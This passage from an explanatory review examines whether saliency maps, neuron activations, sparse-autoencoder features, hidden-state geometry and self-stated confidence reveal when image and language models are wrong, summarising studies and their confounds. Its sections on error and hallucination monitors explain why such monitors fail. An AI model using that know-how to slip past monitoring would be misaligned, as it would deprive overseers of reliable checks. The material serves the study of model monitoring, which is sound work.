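For networks like DenseNet, the saliency map has an exact relation to the score it is supposed to explain. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) described this relation in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, which introduced the class activation map.

DenseNet's last convolutional layer divides the X-ray into a grid of 10 × 10 cells and calculates 1,024 features for each cell. Let $A_k(u,v)$ be the activation of feature $k$ in cell $(u,v)$, and let $H$ and $W$ be the height and width of the grid. The network averages each feature over all cells, a step called global average pooling. It then multiplies each average by a weight $w_{kc}$ for class $c$ and adds a constant $b_c$:

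$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{kc}\left(\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} A_k(u,v)\right).$$

Both steps consist only of additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, so their order doesn't matter. One can first add up the weighted features within each cell and then average over the cells:

$$z_c - b_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v), \qquad M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{kc}A_k(u,v).$$

$M_c$ is the class activation map. Its average is the class score minus the constant, so the map shows how the score is distributed over the image.

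On a four-cell grid, a map with the values 4, 0, 0, 0 and a map with the values 1, 1, 1, 1 both average 1, so they give the same score. They differ only in where the evidence lies. If the chest region covers the first two cells, the first map has an enrichment of 2 and the second has 1.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) showed that its method reduces to the class activation map in such networks. Grad-CAM weights each feature by the average gradient of the class score. Here that gradient is $w_{kc}/(HW)$ in every cell, so the result is the class activation map divided by a constant, with negative values set to zero. Chapagai and colleagues checked this on eight X-rays, and the two calculations differed by at most 0.000016 on maps with a peak of 31.25.

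Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, which loses part of the relation. A map with the values 6, −2, 0 and 0 also has an average of 1, but Grad-CAM displays only the 6. The displayed map can show strong evidence for a finding while omitting the evidence against it.

A doctor who treats the map as independent support for the score is in effect counting the same evidence twice. If the network mistakes a harmless shadow for pneumonia, the shadow raises the score and the map highlights it. The map does add information about location, since enrichment and the margin were almost uncorrelated for flagged findings. But in these data that information didn't help identify wrong flags, because the evidence behind them was in the chest just as often as the evidence behind right ones.

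The derivation doesn't apply to ViT, which has no such pooling step. Enrichment also failed for ViT, so the relation between map and score can't fully explain the failure. The study also tested only one summary of the maps. Measuring the exact position of the saliency within the lungs, or the disagreement between explanation methods, might work better.

### What clinicians do with the maps

Chapagai and colleagues didn't show their maps to doctors, who might notice things that enrichment misses. An earlier randomized trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians could spot a model's mistakes when they were visible in its maps. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it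 was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

Each clinician was to assess two cases without AI and then six with a model's predictions. A standard model made the predictions for three of those six cases, and a model the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to receive predictions with saliency maps and 231 to receive predictions alone.

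One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. In an example from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model's saliency map highlights a patient's bones instead of the lungs. The patient didn't have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

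| Predictions | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The maps reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial therefore can't rule out a useful effect, since 7.2 points would be more than half of the harm. But even with a reduction that large, clinicians with maps would have done worse than clinicians without AI.

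Saliency maps can work as an error alarm only if they differ enough between right and wrong flags and clinicians act on what they show. In the X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, the maps for right and wrong flags were too similar. In the trial, the map could reveal the error, but many clinicians didn't act on it.

Saliency maps also added little for specialists working with a model that was not deliberately biased. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) reports that the type of explanation changed physicians' performance on chest X-rays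 and their trust in the AI, even when the physicians were unaware of it, so asking doctors whether a map helps them is not a reliable test.

An alternative is to hide predictions that are probably wrong instead of relying on clinicians to spot them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and similar cases. The study used the correct diagnoses to decide what to hide, so the program withheld every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the withheld predictions were right. No signal in the X-ray study separates wrong predictions from right ones nearly this well.

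For the conditions with withheld predictions, clinicians working alone chose the right treatment 62% of the time. Their accuracy fell to 50% when they saw the predictions, which were mostly wrong, and was only 55% when the predictions were hidden. The researchers compared each setup only with clinicians working alone, so the five-point gain from hiding predictions is uncertain. Everyone also saw the cases without AI first, so fatigue could have contributed to the later errors.

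Hiding the predictions reduced unnecessary treatment. Clinicians treated 41% of the conditions patients didn't have, down from 55% when they saw the predictions and close to the 40% when they worked alone. But they failed to treat 42% of the conditions patients did have, compared with 41% when they saw the predictions and 31% when they worked alone. One possible reason is that they took a withheld prediction to mean the condition was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this.

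## Activation strength and the geometry of hidden states

Researchers often name a unit inside a model after the inputs that activate it most. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) gives the example of a "cat neuron", which is active only for images of cats. It's natural to assume that the model is recognising a cat when this neuron is strongly active. Similarly, a strongly active "reasoning" unit in a language model can look like evidence that the model is reasoning and that its answer is trustworthy.

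A named unit's strong activation can fail to show that an answer is correct for two reasons. The unit may track something other than what its name suggests. Even if the name is accurate, the unit can be strongly active when the answer is wrong. For example, when a classifier mistakes a fox for a cat, its cat neuron is probably active.

### Selective neurons are not the most important ones

Early studies asked whether units with clear names matter more to a network than other units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each unit in an image classifier is for one class:

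$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8.

The researchers then switched off one unit at a time and measured how much worse the network performed. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from switching it off was only 0.095. In a network that classifies small photographs, it was −0.428, so switching off more selective units tended to do less damage, but this relation came almost entirely from the early layers.

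*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argues that averaging accuracy over all classes hides what selective units do. Switching off a unit selective for beds hardly changed overall accuracy but made the network much worse at recognising bed-related scenes. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), however, describes a study that discouraged selectivity during training and found that networks could do without it.

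Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, also considered activation strength. In three small image classifiers, the units most selective for a class were not necessarily the most active when the network was shown that class. Neither selectivity nor activation strength was enough to tell how important a unit was.

These studies measured a unit's importance to the network. They did not compare its activation between right and wrong answers.

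### "Reasoning" features that depend on a few words

Single neurons in language models are often hard to name because they are active for several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. They name each feature based on the texts on which it is most active. To find features for reasoning, they typically compare text containing written-out reasoning with other text and pick the features whose activation differs most.

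Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested what this procedure finds. They took passages of up to 64 tokens from reasoning texts and from ordinary web pages and recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage. They ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation:

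$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s}.$$

If activations followed normal distributions, a $d$ of 0.8 would mean that the feature is more active on a random reasoning passage than on a random web passage 71% of the time. The top 100 features separated the two kinds of text, with an average $d$ between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the model, the layer and the set of reasoning texts.

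But the selected features depended heavily on which reasoning texts the researchers used. One set of texts contained difficult mathematics problems and the other contained general questions. In the Gemma 3 models, the two sets shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features, which is surprisingly few if the features track reasoning in general.

In their main test, Ma and colleagues inserted words into text without reasoning. For each feature, they found the words that activated it most, such as "wait" or "first". They inserted three of these words, or a few short phrases, into a web passage and checked whether the feature became more active. They tried eight ways of inserting the words and counted only the one with the largest effect. In the 14 main combinations of model, layer and reasoning texts, 45% to 90% of the features became noticeably more active.

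This range includes features with effects as small as a $d$ of 0.2. Only 23% to 66% had a large effect of 0.8 or more. In two older Gemma 2 models, at most 8% of the features had a large effect, though 43% to 56% had at least a small one. The researchers compared the altered passages with the originals, not with passages that had random words inserted, so part of the effect could come from the disruption itself.

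The remaining features needed more context than a few words, so the researchers used another model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples. It analyzed up to 20 of these features in each combination and proposed what pattern activated each one. It then generated texts with the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning texts to remove the pattern. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature to at least half of its maximum on the reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features in the main experiments qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

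One of these features was active when the model read someone planning a solution in the first person. It was also active on an account of filtering a colony's water supply and inspecting the storage tanks, which used the same words "first" and "next" and adverbs such as "thoroughly". It was not active on a plain explanation of how many stickers Jane has left if she starts with 7 and gives away 4. The feature seems to track a style of writing that often accompanies reasoning.

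Some of the counterexamples are debatable. One text that was supposed to contain no reasoning explains how to review a novel, which arguably involves some. Gemini 3 Pro also made the final judgment on its own counterexamples. The criteria are strict, since a feature that only partly tracks reasoning fails. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that information about reasoning could be spread across many features.

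They also suggest why sparse autoencoders would find such cues. Training penalises active features, which in a simplified model means subtracting a fixed amount from every feature's value and setting the small ones to zero. Suppose that reasoning text always contributes 3 to a feature for the word "wait" and 0.3 to each of 100 other features that together represent the reasoning. The two parts have the same sum of squares, because $3^2 = 100 \times 0.3^2$. If the penalty subtracts 0.5, the "wait" feature falls to 2.5 and the other 100 drop to zero.

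The study tests what a feature tracks, not whether the model's answers are right. A feature that only detects "wait" could still help predict errors if the model writes "wait" more often when it struggles. A feature that really tracked reasoning might be just as active during a faulty deduction as during a sound one. In a small experiment, the researchers amplified each of the top three "reasoning" features in Gemma-3-12B separately. Accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the feature. Artificial amplification may differ from natural activation, however.

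### Large values that carry little information

Some of the largest activations in language models are almost the same whatever the input. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports them in a wide range of models. In LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, the largest activation was 2,622, while the median was 0.2. At most four activations in the model's hidden states for a short text were this extreme. They always appeared in the same two positions in a token's list of numbers, and only for the first token and the first full stop or line break.

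Across 100 texts, the largest activation had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, about 6% of the mean. Ordinary activations vary far more relative to their size.

Sun and colleagues tested the role of these values by changing them in one layer. Setting them to zero reduced LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five standard tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, about what guessing would give. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero had no such effect. But when the researchers replaced each massive activation with its average over other texts, accuracy was 68.94%. The model depends on these large values but not on their variation from text to text, so they work like the constant $b$ in the equation $y = wx + b$.

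A signal with the same value for every answer has an AUROC of 0.5. The large size of massive activations doesn't by itself distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Their values vary slightly, but Sun and colleagues didn't test whether this variation is related to correctness. Newer models also have massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, the hidden state of the token with the massive activation hardly changes between tasks.

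Massive activations also help explain the attention sinks described earlier. In the layers after massive activations appear, most of the attention goes to the tokens that have them. A tool that highlights the strongest activations in such a model would therefore mostly highlight the start of the text and punctuation, as would a tool that highlights the strongest attention.

The size of a hidden state is a poor signal for a related reason. A hidden state $h$ has a length, $\lVert h \rVert$, the square root of the sum of its squared activations, and a direction, $h / \lVert h \rVert$. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same direction, but their lengths are 5 and 10. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained separate linear probes on the full hidden state, its direction and its length to recognise whether a text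 was truthful, toxic, or positive in tone. The table shows the probes' accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where guessing gives about 50%.

| Task | Complete hidden state | Direction only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 81.6% | 81.1% | 53.8% |
| Tone of short film reviews | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% |
| Toxicity of comments | 84.0% | 83.9% | 53.1% |
| Tone of long film reviews | 88.5% | 88.4% | 47.9% |

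The results were similar across seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Removing the length barely reduced the probes' performance, and length alone was nearly useless. The probes classified existing texts, so the experiment doesn't directly show whether a model's own mistakes can be detected from length. The truthfulness task comes closest to testing this, and length did little better there.

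Like massive activations, the length of a hidden state can still affect what a model computes and writes without indicating what the text is about. When Aparin and Gaintseva pushed hidden states strongly towards a concept, lengthening the resulting states by 20% reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. The change had little effect on how well the model expressed the concept.

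The length of a hidden state also depends heavily on the token's position. For the last token of a prompt in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the standard deviation of the length was 8% of the average. Across all prompt tokens, it was 140%, because the first token's hidden state is much longer than the others. Differences in activation size between tokens at different positions can therefore simply reflect their positions.

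### A false warning caused by token position

Chen (2026), in *Lingtai*, reports how differences in position made a signal seem to foresee coding errors. The signal compares a model's hidden state at each token with 161 anchors, which are the hidden states the same model produces for the names of programming concepts. The similarity to anchor $c_i$ is

$$k_i = e^{-(2 - 2\cos(h,\,c_i))},$$

where the cosine is 1 if $h$ and $c_i$ have the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity is 1 in the first case and about 0.14 in the second. Concept activity is the variance of the 161 similarities, so it is high when the hidden state is much closer to some concepts than to others.

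Concept activity correlates with how uncertain a model is about its next token. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the rank correlation was 0.297, compared with 0.011 for random anchors. But the named concepts weren't necessary for this, since the variance of the 3,584 numbers in the raw hidden state had a stronger correlation of 0.384.

An earlier analysis had suggested that concept activity could also detect a wrong continuation before the model wrote it, with F1 scores of 0.809 and 0.842. It compared the tokens where failed programs first departed from a reference solution with tokens from programs that passed their tests. The tokens from the passing programs came from other positions and were not matched to those from the failed programs.

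In 84% of the failed programs, this departure came at the first token, so the analysis mostly compared the beginnings of failed programs with later parts of successful ones. Any quantity that differs between the start of a program and the rest would seem to predict failure.

Suppose a signal is always 5 at the first token and 3 at every later token, whether or not the program works. If 84% of the tokens from failed programs are first tokens, but only 1% of those from successful programs are, the signal separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.92, even though it contains no information about errors.

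Chen corrected this by drawing each successful program's comparison point from the same distribution of positions as in the failed programs. OpenCoder-1.5B-Base, the small coding model used in the audit, failed 83 of the 163 programming problems. The table shows the AUROC for separating failed programs from successful ones, with 95% intervals for concept activity.

| Signal | End of the prompt | Just before the departure | At the departure |
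|---|---|---|---|
| Concept activity | 0.619 (0.533 to 0.709) | 0.604 (0.517 to 0.691) | 0.494 (0.408 to 0.589) |
| Uncertainty about the next token | 0.694 | 0.621 | 0.571 |

At the departure, where a warning of an error should be clearest, concept activity was no better than guessing. The two earlier values are above chance, but they are not independent evidence because they mostly use the same hidden states. When a program departs at its first token, the token just before the departure is the end of the prompt.

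Simple baselines did as well. Prompt length alone had an AUROC of 0.642, and the model's average uncertainty while reading the prompt had an AUROC of 0.622. The small signal at the end of the prompt may therefore reflect the problem's difficulty, which one can estimate without looking at any concepts.

Even a perfectly matched comparison would not show exactly when an error begins. Chen notes that a departure from the reference solution only marks where the two texts differ. A program that uses a different variable name, for example, departs from the reference but can still be correct.

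The audit is a small, single-author study of one model, and it uses only one summary of the hidden state. The interval at the departure extends to 0.589, so a weak signal is still possible. The direction of the hidden state might also contain information that the variance misses. But the false result came from the choice of tokens to compare, and the same mistake could affect any signal that changes during an answer. Chen withdrew the earlier claim and now relies on external checks, such as running the program's tests, to determine whether an answer is correct.

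### Signals that fail when subjects are mixed

Other detectors use statistics that summarise the geometry of a whole answer's hidden states. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) tested three such statistics on answers with different kinds of faults.

Two of them measure how spread out the hidden states are. For an answer with $m$ tokens, one first calculates an $m \times m$ table, $G$, by multiplying the hidden states of every pair of tokens number by number and adding up the results. The table's eigenvalues, $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$, describe how far the hidden states extend in $m$ perpendicular directions. The hidden score is their average logarithm,

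$$\text{HS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \lambda_i,$$

and the matrix entropy measures how evenly they share their total:

$$\text{ME} = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i \log q_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

If two tokens have hidden states of length 1 at right angles to each other, both eigenvalues are 1, the hidden score is 0 and the matrix entropy is 0.69. If the hidden states point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, the hidden score falls to −0.83 and the matrix entropy falls to 0.20. Doubling the length of both hidden states would raise the hidden score by 1.39 but leave the matrix entropy unchanged.

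The attention score measures how much each token attends to itself. If $A^{(k)}_{jj}$ is the weight that token $j$ gives itself in head $k$, and the layer has $n$ heads, then

$$\text{AS} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log A^{(k)}_{jj}.$$

For each of the three statistics, a high value counts as a warning, so the AUROC here is the chance that a faulty answer has a higher value than a correct one.

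The researchers started with 550 correct answers about multiplication, the years of historical events, and how often a word appears in a list. Each answer was a number in a fixed sentence, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." They then introduced one fault at a time by changing the number, adding a word such as "maybe", pairing the answer with a different question, cutting it short, or repeating it up to four times with conflicting numbers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read these sentences but didn't write them, so the experiment shows how hidden states differ when a model reads a false statement, which may not be the same as when it makes a mistake itself.

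The first four columns of results show the AUROC for the largest numerical errors, first for each subject and then with the subjects pooled. The last two columns show the pooled results for answers that contradict themselves and answers that stop early.

| Statistic | Multiplication | History | Counting | All subjects | Self-contradicting | Cut short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
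| Matrix entropy | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

The hidden score detected errors in multiplication well, but its AUROC fell to 0.57 when the subjects were pooled. Part of the drop comes from its weaker performance on history and counting, which brings the average AUROC over the three subjects down to about 0.71. The rest, from 0.71 to 0.57, comes from comparing answers across subjects.

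When three subjects are about equally common, two thirds of the pairs of right and wrong answers come from different subjects. Suppose the hidden score is always higher for history than for multiplication. It then ranks a wrong history answer and a right multiplication answer correctly, but misranks a right history answer and a wrong multiplication answer. These pairs average 0.5. Combining them with the one third of pairs from the same subject, at 0.71, gives 0.57, which matches the reported value. The same calculation comes within about 0.02 of the results for the other two statistics.

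Pooling hides a real signal here, whereas in the X-ray study, pooling different findings probably created part of an apparent one. Calculating the AUROC within each group as well as for the whole test addresses both problems. But a monitor for a general chatbot has to apply one threshold to questions on every subject, so the low pooled value is the more realistic measure of how the monitor would perform.

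The results for self-contradicting answers are worse than chance. With an AUROC of 0.03, the hidden score almost always ranked self-contradicting answers as more trustworthy than correct ones. Someone who used the score to decide which answers to check would check the self-contradicting ones last. Reversing the score would fix this but would also reverse its ranking of numerical errors.

Length and repetition may explain this result. A sentence repeated four times produces many similar hidden states, which make the smallest eigenvalues tiny and lower the hidden score. Each token also has more earlier text to attend to, so it gives less weight to itself, which lowers the attention score. Matrix entropy can rise with the number of tokens. For multiplication, the hidden and attention scores both had AUROCs of 0.00 for self-contradicting answers and 0.99 for answers cut short, while matrix entropy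 had 0.99 and 0.00. Self-contradiction lengthens the text and cutting an answer short shortens it, so these results are what one would expect if the statistics mainly measured length.

Yeats and colleagues found a way to repair the pooled results for wrong numbers. They compared each answer with altered versions of itself, which they made by adding −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number. For 2438, the altered versions range from 2433 to 2443. If $f$ is one of the statistics, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its average and standard deviation over the altered versions, the normalized score is

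$$f^* = \frac{f - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

A correct answer should have a lower value than its altered versions, whereas a wrong one shouldn't. Because all the versions concern the same question, differences between subjects largely cancel out. For small numerical errors, normalization raised the pooled AUROC from about 0.56 to 0.96 for the hidden score and matrix entropy, and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the attention score.

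This repair relies on the answers being numbers. It requires finding the exact part of the response to change and choosing plausible alternatives, which is much harder for an explanation or a piece of advice. The alternatives also suited the test, because every small error in the counting questions was off by exactly 1, so one of the six altered versions was always correct. The method also requires running the model on seven versions of each response. One could instead use those versions to check which number the model assigns the highest probability, but the study doesn't include this baseline.

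The reported scores are also somewhat too high, because the researchers calculated each statistic in all 32 layers and reported the best result on the same data. This matters most for scores close to chance. With 80 right and 80 wrong answers to counting questions, a statistic unrelated to correctness would often reach 0.53 in a single layer, and choosing the best of 32 layers makes this even more likely. For numerical errors, the best layer was usually 30 or 31 in multiplication but 16 in history, so a monitor that reads a single layer would do worse than the table suggests on at least one of these subjects.

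## Confidence that a model states about its own answer

Users of a commercial chatbot usually can't inspect its attention or hidden states, but they can ask how sure it is. This works with any model that can write a number and takes at most one extra request, whereas self-consistency requires repeated runs.

Early results were encouraging. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that language models can sometimes judge whether their own answers are true, according to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that asking instruction-following models to state their confidence as a number could work better than reading their token probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) describes this advantage as better calibration and notes that the models were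 still overconfident when asked in a simple way. Better calibration doesn't imply better discrimination, so these results left open how well the stated number separates right answers from wrong ones.

### A rating that predicts the model's next decision

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked whether stated confidence is best understood as an estimate of correctness. He adapted an experiment in which a rodent judges which odour dominates a mixture, then either waits for a reward or gives up and starts a new trial.

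In the first phase of the language-model version, the model answers a question. In a separate prompt, it then sees the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be right, either on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or as a number from 0 to 100. In the second phase, it sees both again and decides whether to give the answer to an imaginary user or abstain. The model is not told about this decision before it rates its confidence.

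The main experiment used four models that answered without writing out any reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B. They answered 2,000 factual questions with four options each, adapted from the SimpleQA benchmark, and 500 science questions with ten options each from MMLU-Pro. They got 29% to 65% right, depending on the model and benchmark. For comparison, Kumaran also recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option, calibrated on other questions.

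Two AUROCs measure how well each signal predicts correctness and how well it predicts the later decision. The second is the chance that an answer the model later commits to has a higher score than one it withholds. Their difference is the decision–truth gap:

$$\Delta_{DT} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

The table shows the results across the eight combinations of model and benchmark. The median for the numeric rating excludes Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where more than 98% of the ratings were 100.

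| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Decision–truth gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step rating | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Numeric rating | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

Stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, and it predicted the model's behavior better than it predicted correctness. The standard prompt for the second phase urged caution and warned that some questions had no correct option. A neutral prompt without the warning cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%, but the gaps for stated confidence remained.

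An earlier experiment, which offered models abstention as a fifth option, had a similar result. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models tested, even after accounting for token probability, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Could the rating be an honest estimate after all?

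A decision–truth gap doesn't prove that a rating measures something other than correctness. The model might estimate its chance of being right as well as it can, then withhold every answer whose estimate falls below some threshold.

Suppose a model states 80% confidence for half of its answers and 40% for the other half, and the answers are correct at those rates. It commits to the first half and withholds the second. The rating predicts this decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Its AUROC for correctness is only 0.71, because a fifth of the answers rated 80% are wrong and two fifths of those rated 40% are right. Although the rating is perfectly calibrated, the gap between the two AUROCs is 0.29, which is larger than any in the table.

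To test this account, Kumaran used token probability as a stand-in for the evidence that an answer is right, since token probability predicted correctness best. A linear regression predicts each rating from the token probability, and the residual is the actual rating minus the predicted one. If two answers have the same token probability, and so the same predicted rating of 75, but the AI model rates them 90 and 60, their residuals are +15 and −15.

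Kumaran argues that if the rating is only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual should be noise and predict nothing. If the rating also reflects a separate readiness to stand by an answer, the residual should predict the decision but not correctness. The results matched the second prediction. For the ten-step rating, the residual had a median AUROC of about 0.65 for the decision and 0.49 for correctness. By contrast, token probability still predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63) after Kumaran removed what it shared with the rating.

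This experiment can't separate a readiness to commit from a consistent misjudgement of correctness, because errors in an estimate can also drive a decision. Suppose a model overestimates its chances on questions about familiar names, so it rates those answers too highly and commits to them. The residual would then predict the decision but not correctness, as Kumaran found, even though the model is only applying a threshold to a mistaken estimate.

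That distinction matters little for catching errors. When Kumaran used all three signals together to predict correctness, typically only about 2% of the explained variation was unique to the ratings. For these models, asking for a confidence rating adds almost nothing if the token probabilities are available.

### Models that reason before they answer

Token probability is a weaker alternative to stated confidence in models that write out their reasoning, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model gives it. The answer token can then have a probability close to 1 whether or not the answer is right. Kumaran tried to avoid this problem on two benchmarks by cutting the reasoning off at 95% of its length and asking for the current answer. Even so, stated confidence had a higher AUROC for correctness than token probability in four of the seven comparisons.

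The decision–truth gap remained when Kumaran tested Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120b and the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B on four benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The rating predicted the model's decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median gap of 0.16. Across all the experiments, with and without reasoning, the rating's AUROC for correctness ranged from 0.51 to 0.77.

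These models had their own reasoning available both when they rated an answer and when they chose whether to commit to it. A persuasive but faulty argument could therefore raise the rating and make the model more likely to commit, which alone would produce a gap.

### The later decision is already visible in Gemma's hidden state

Kumaran trained linear probes on Gemma 4's hidden state just after its answer, before the model had seen any mention of abstaining. A probe for whether the model would later abstain reached an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, the two scores were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the decision to abstain appears only after the model has answered.

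The two probes' directions in the hidden state were almost exactly perpendicular (cosine −0.01), which Kumaran interprets as evidence that the model represents the decision and correctness separately. The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is stronger evidence, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular anyway.

Kumaran used steering to test whether this state influences the model's decision to abstain. He subtracted the average hidden state for the 100 lowest-rated answers from the average for the 100 highest-rated ones to get a direction from low to high stated confidence. He then removed the part it shared with a similar direction for token probability. Pushing Gemma 4's hidden state towards low confidence while it was deciding made it abstain more often. Pushing it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because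 the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering.

Steering along the direction for token probability also changed how often the model abstained, so the decision to abstain doesn't depend only on the direction for the rating. Kumaran tested steering only in Gemma 4, because the two directions were too similar to separate in Gemma 3, and used 200 questions.

### Why a nearly constant rating can't separate answers

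Models commonly give high confidence ratings to most of their answers. Gemma 4, which gave 100 to almost every MMLU-Pro answer, is an extreme case. Cacioli (2026) tested seven open models on 524 trivia questions in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, after publicly registering the hypotheses and analysis plan. On average, 91.7% of a model's ratings were 95 or higher, and two models never gave a rating below 50. The AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers by their ratings ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, where 0.5 is chance.

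A narrow range is not a problem in itself, because AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. The problem is ties. When a rating takes only two values, its AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{r - w}{2},$$

where $r$ is the share of right answers that get the higher value and $w$ is the share of wrong answers that get it.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and gives its top rating to 92 of its answers. In the best case, all eight lower ratings go to wrong answers. Then the share of right answers with the top rating, $r$, is 1, and the share of wrong answers with it, $w$, is 32/40, or 0.8. The AUROC is only 0.6, because the rating can't distinguish the other 32 wrong answers from the 60 right ones.

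Cacioli also tried a ten-step verbal scale, but accuracy fell below 5% for five of the seven models. The prompt asked the model to rate "the answer above" before it had given one, which may have caused the drop. Kumaran used a nearly identical prompt but sent it as a separate request after the answer, so it could not affect accuracy.

Numbers may be an especially poor way for a model to express doubt. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short stories in which, for example, a pencil is in one of three boxes and the text rules out one or two of them. When two boxes were still possible, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases if it completed a sentence with a word such as "is" or "might", 27% if it could say "I don't know", and 80% if it had to give a score from 1 to 5.

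The researchers then amplified 20 internal features linked to uncertainty, which corrected about 94% of the wording errors but only 1 of the 241 errors in the scores. But they didn't ask for an answer in the score prompt, so some top scores could reflect certainty that the story left the question open.

### Attempts to repair the rating

In a study of self-consistency, Cacioli tried to train a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give more informative confidence ratings. Before training, 97.7% of the model's ratings were near the maximum, and their AUROC was 0.554. The model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer had a higher AUROC, 0.701. To create the training data, Cacioli had the model answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The target confidence for each question depended on how many of the ten answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

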